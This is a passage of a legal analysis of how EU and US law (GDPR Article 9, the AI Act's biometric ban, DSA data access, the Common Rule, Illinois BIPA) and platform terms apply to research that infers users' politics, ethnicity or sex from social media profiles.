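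None of the three cases involved a classifier, and the Court has not said how reliable a guess must be. It is also unclear whether a follow list is special category data before anyone analyses it. If all data that could reveal ethnicity counted, surnames would too. The EDPB took a narrower view in its 2019 guidelines on video surveillance, which apply Article 9 to footage when someone processes it to deduce a sensitive trait.

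Regulators have applied the rule on political opinions to views inferred from users' interests. In 2023 the European Commission ran advertisements on X in the Netherlands promoting a proposed law, and excluded users whom X associated with certain parties and politicians. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reprimanded the Commission in December 2024 for processing political opinions unlawfully.

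### What users have "manifestly made public"

One exception, in Article 9(2)(e), covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", but it probably covers very little of a study based on public profiles.

In *Meta Platforms*, the Court asked whether the user had "intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action" to make the data accessible to everyone. To check this, under the EDPB's draft on research, researchers should verify that people who post publicly "can only do so after having adjusted the necessary settings". X accounts are public by default, so on a literal reading most X users fail this check. Bluesky has no private accounts. For services without such settings, the Court required users to have explicitly agreed, after being clearly informed, that anyone could see what they entered.

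The exception also covers only what the person disclosed. The Court held in 2024 that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems did not entitle Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation by mentioning it at a public event. By the same reasoning, a user who writes "lifelong Green voter" in a biography has published that fact but not a left–right score computed from 200 follows. A user has not published what a friend's photograph shows, either.

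The exception applies most clearly to politicians. The EDPB gives the example of political scientists who study opinions that politicians have expressed on social media. It also accepts a study of young adults' mental health that uses public profiles, but only because the platform's users had actively chosen to make their profiles public. The researchers in that example also notify the users through the platform and let them object.

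### The research exception

The imagined study would therefore depend on Article 9(2)(j) of the GDPR, which allows scientific research without consent only if another EU law or a national law provides for it, so the rules vary by country. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act permits such research if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the people studied, and German states have comparable rules for their own universities. Sweden requires researchers to obtain ethical approval. The EDPB lists these laws, along with Danish, Finnish, French and Italian ones, but says it has not reviewed them. Where no such law applies, researchers usually need explicit consent.

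The researchers must also show that the project is scientific research. The EDPB's draft presumes this if a project meets six conditions:

- a systematic method
- adherence to ethical standards
- results that others can check
- independent and qualified researchers
- an aim of adding to society's knowledge
- the potential to do so

Under the draft definition of scientific research, a retailer that analyses its customers for marketing does not qualify. The draft is not final, and the EU may soon adopt its own definition. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, notes that no EU instrument yet defines research in its binding provisions. The Commission proposed a definition in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, but negotiations on the final text had not started by late November 2026. Science Europe, in its *Position Statement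 on the Digital Omnibus*, asks for a definition based on a project's methods, not on its expected contribution to innovation.

Besides satisfying Article 9, the study needs an ordinary legal basis. A state university would normally rely on its public task. A private one could rely on a legitimate interest, for which the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) set three conditions: the interest must be lawful and clearly stated, the processing must be necessary for it, and the users' rights must not outweigh it. Necessity is hard to show here, because the processing has no legal basis if a few thousand consenting users could answer the question as well as a million profiles.

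The research exception requires safeguards. Because the study processes sensitive data on a large scale, the team must first write a data protection impact assessment, which analyzes the risks to the people concerned. The team must also replace usernames with codes as soon as the research allows. The EDPB suggests ethical review, restricted access and penalties for attempts at re-identification. It also wants researchers to consider discrimination and stigma, including effects on relatives and disadvantaged groups. US review boards mostly don't assess such long-range effects.

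The researchers must also tell people what they are doing. In the EDPB's view, this duty covers data that researchers generate themselves, such as a person's gender added to a dataset. They may skip individual messages if sending them would take disproportionate effort, as a million messages probably would, but should then inform the public in other ways, such as on a website. Users can object to the processing, although national law or an overriding public interest may limit that right.

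Removing usernames before sending the files to Illinois would not necessarily end these duties. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) explains that, under the EDPB's 2026 draft on anonymisation, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. An AI search for one person now costs a few dollars, so the Illinois team would struggle to argue that it could not identify anyone.

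In 2018 the non-profit EU DisinfoLab studied the political origins of tweets about the Benalla affair, a scandal involving a French presidential aide, and published spreadsheets with data on more than 55,000 accounts. It had classified over 3,300 of them by political leaning. In 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined the organisation €2,700 and one researcher €1,200. The authority accepted that such research can be lawful, but ruled that publishing the raw data without pseudonyms was not.

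### The AI Act's ban on reading race and politics from bodies

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that categorise people individually "based on their biometric data to deduce or infer their race, political opinions", religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that the ban covers only these "certain sensitive characteristics". Sex and age are again not on the list, so the ban doesn't cover software that labels a profile picture "female, 30 to 39". Such software may still count as high-risk, a category that is regulated rather than banned.

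According to Freshfields, a law firm, the Commission's guidelines apply the ban only if a system meets every one of several conditions. Applied to the imagined study:

- **Politics from follows:** allowed under this article, because a follow list is not biometric data.
- **Politics from faces, as in Kosinski's work:** covered by the ban.
- **Race from profile pictures:** covered by the ban. The text lists "race" but not "ethnic origin", so it is uncertain whether a label such as "Hispanic" counts.

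The AI Act's definition of biometric data helps explain why faces fall under its ban so easily. Under the GDPR, biometric data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act drops that requirement, so a face embedding can count as biometric data even if nobody uses it to recognise anyone.

CMS, another law firm, cites the Commission's guidelines for an example of a banned system that closely resembles the study. The system uses biometric data to sort people on a social media platform by assumed political orientation. In the guidelines' full example, the system does this to send users political messages, but the article itself does not mention that purpose.

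The imagined study might be exempt from the ban under Article 2(6), which covers AI systems "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The exemption should cover a classifier that the team trains and uses only for this study, but not Face++ or a general-purpose model, which their developers built for other customers. Under the Act's preamble, any other AI system used in research remains subject to the Act's rules. Alizadeh and colleagues recommended limiting profiling by browsing models to approved research, but approval alone would not exempt a system that infers race from photographs. The classifier could also lose its exemption if the team later released it to the public.

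The ban has its own exception for the "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images". An engineer who labels training pictures by skin colour to check that a dataset is balanced can rely on it. Labelling profile pictures to compare the people in them is closer to what the ban targets, though a researcher might argue that it is the same operation. A system that returned only the ethnic mix of a whole group might fall outside the ban because it does not categorise people individually. No court has tested these readings.

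The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU AI Act and has been in force since July 2026, did not change the Act's biometric ban or research exemption. The original proposal did not touch the prohibited practices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The final text added a ban on "nudification" apps and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which affects the timetable for software that infers sex or age.

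### Access to data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two ways to request data from very large platforms. Article 40(12) covers data that are already public. For non-public data, such as the posts a recommender showed to each user, researchers apply under Article 40(4) to a national regulator, which vets the applicants. A regulation that took effect in October 2025 sets out the procedure. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Ireland's regulator makes the final decision for X, Meta and TikTok because their EU headquarters are there.

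Both routes are limited to research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights or elections. A study of whether X hides posts by minority users fits well, but a study of which hashtags each ethnic group prefers does not. The American half of the sample is also hard to justify, because the risk has to arise in the EU.

Researchers who gain access to platform data under the DSA may still not be allowed to infer users' ethnicity from it. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's (2025) reading of the EDPB's draft guidelines, the DSA creates no new legal basis, so each use of the data must also satisfy the GDPR, including Article 9 for sensitive traits.

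In practice, researchers have had difficulty using the public-data route. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping. The Commission had also provisionally found that Meta and TikTok made access too burdensome. X was still carrying out its compliance plan in December 2026, so researchers cannot yet judge whether the plan works. Bluesky is too small to fall under Article 40.

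### The United States: light federal rules and one expensive state law

In the US, a study that infers these traits from public profiles could go ahead with little or no review. The federal rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, apply when an investigator "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information" about a living person, or interacts with one. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording it or that nobody would make it public. A review office can conclude that public profiles do not meet this definition, in which case the study is not human-subjects research. Even if the study does count as human-subjects research, an exemption covers secondary research on publicly available identifiable information.

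Cautious review boards have a reason to hesitate over the word "generates" in the Common Rule. A user's photograph is public, but the label "Hispanic, probably Republican" did not exist until the researcher produced it. It is unsettled whether that label is private information, and courts have rarely ruled on the matter because review boards normally settle such questions themselves. The Common Rule formally binds federally supported research, although many universities apply it to all their research.

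Voter records are public, but states restrict their use. California allows scholarly, journalistic, political, election and governmental uses, and other states set narrower limits. Researchers need to check the terms of each state whose file they use.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 poses a greater financial risk. It requires a private organisation to get a written release before it collects a "scan of hand or face geometry". People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, and a 2024 amendment limits each person to a single award. About 3.7% of Americans live in Illinois, so a sample of 500,000 Americans would include about 19,000 people from the state, and damages at $1,000 each would come to about $19 million.

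Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act excludes photographs, but several courts have held that it covers scanning a face in a photograph. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case of this kind. It is less clear whether the act covers classifying faces without identifying anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the numerical "face signatures" Meta computed for people who did not use Facebook fell outside the act because they could not identify anyone. An embedding from a face-recognition network such as VGGFace2 would be harder to defend on that ground than a label giving only a person's predicted sex or ethnicity.

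An Illinois university may be exempt from the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. The act exempts financial institutions that are subject to a federal banking privacy law, and federal courts have dismissed suits against universities on this ground because they handle student loans. State universities are exempt as government bodies. A company that ran the face analysis for the researchers would have neither defence. Texas and Washington also have biometric laws, but these target commercial uses and do not let individuals sue in the same way.

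### What the platforms forbid

Platform terms can be stricter than the law. X's 2025 developer rules require anyone who uses its data to "Never derive or infer, or store derived or inferred, potentially sensitive characteristics" of users. The rules list political affiliation and racial or ethnic origin among these characteristics, but not sex or age. X allows aggregate analysis only if the analyst stores no personal data, such as user IDs. The imagined study would break this rule even if it published only totals, because it has to store each label with an account during the analysis.

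X's rules are more lenient about matching accounts to offline records than about inferring politics from follows. Without the user's opt-in consent, a developer may match only on information that the person supplied or that is public, and only in ways the person would reasonably expect. Matching accounts to voter files by name and city could arguably meet these conditions. A researcher might then be allowed to attach a home address and registered party to an account, but not to guess the party from the account's follows, even though guessing is usually less intrusive.

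Meta's developer terms mainly restrict how people use the data. They prohibit discrimination, surveillance, decisions about eligibility for things such as housing or credit, and attempts to re-identify anyone. Approved researchers can study public posts through the Meta Content Library, but mostly inside a closed computing environment, where it is hard to run their own face classifier or bring in a voter file.

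Reddit's 2024 Public Content Policy bars using its content to identify people, perform facial recognition or run background checks. Reddit's later rules for developers also prohibit inferring sensitive characteristics such as health or political affiliation. The Zurich team's profiling prompts would have broken those rules even without the fake identities.

Bluesky publishes posts and follows through an open protocol, so anyone can collect them without a developer account, and it has no comparable way to stop inference. In November 2024 an employee of the AI company Hugging Face published a dataset of one million Bluesky posts, then withdrew it after users protested. Bluesky has since proposed a setting that would let users state whether they accept reuse of their data, but compliance would be voluntary.

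A researcher who scrapes a platform instead of using its official interface may not have accepted its terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California held that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged out. Meta then rewrote its terms to cover logged-out collection, but it is doubtful whether a contract can bind someone who never agreed to it. Under X's terms, anyone who views more than a million posts in a day owes $15,000 for each additional million.

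Ignoring a platform's objections could also matter under data protection law. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest that organisations exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping. The draft covers only private organisations that train generative AI, so it does not bind the universities, but a regulator could apply the same reasoning when weighing users' expectations.

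### When a recommender learns politics unasked

The law is least settled on unintended inferences. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's reconstruction of X's recommender arranged users from left to right politically, although it was not designed to do so. Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", for example to predict preferences or behaviour. The EDPB's draft guidelines on the DSA (2025) count behavioural analysis for prediction as profiling. By that standard, a recommender that predicts whom a user will want to follow is profiling, whether or not it has learned users' political positions.

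Whether it also processes special category data is a harder question. If it does, X would need explicit consent or another exception. The *Meta Platforms* ruling supports the view that it does, since a company's aim is irrelevant if its processing reveals a protected trait. The EDPB's draft repeats this and adds that special category data may include data derived from profiling.

However, X's system has no field for politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the left–right direction only by comparing the embedding with political positions that other researchers had already estimated. One can argue that the embedding reveals nothing about users' politics until somebody makes that comparison. If the possibility of making it were enough, an online bookshop's recommender would probably hold special category data as well. The Court has not ruled on an embedding of this kind.

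Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe a dilemma over whether the law covers such profiles. If it does, regulators must set a threshold for what counts as a political opinion, and many ordinary AI systems may be illegal. If it does not, platforms could use the researchers' own method to target people by their politics while claiming to comply.

The second danger seems smaller than they suggest. A platform that extracted the left–right direction and used it for targeting would be inferring political opinions on purpose, which Article 9 plainly covers. The DSA goes further for advertising. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), final since September, confirm that platforms may not show advertisements based on profiling with special category data, even where the GDPR would permit the processing. Platforms that don't audit their recommenders still have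 a loophole, because they can say they didn't know about the political profiles an audit would have revealed, although under *Meta Platforms* that may be no defence.

The final guidelines also say that showing someone particular content could sometimes count as an automated "decision" under Article 22, which restricts decisions with serious effects on a person. Very large platforms must in any case offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. The EDPB (2025) says in a factsheet that platforms should present both options equally when someone first uses the service, and should stop collecting data for profiling once a user chooses the version without profiling.

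Removing the political direction from the embedding, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did in their reconstruction, would be a more targeted way to stop X from processing political opinions unintentionally. But to find that direction, X would first have to estimate or ask for the politics of some of its users, and it would need an exception under Article 9 to process that information deliberately.
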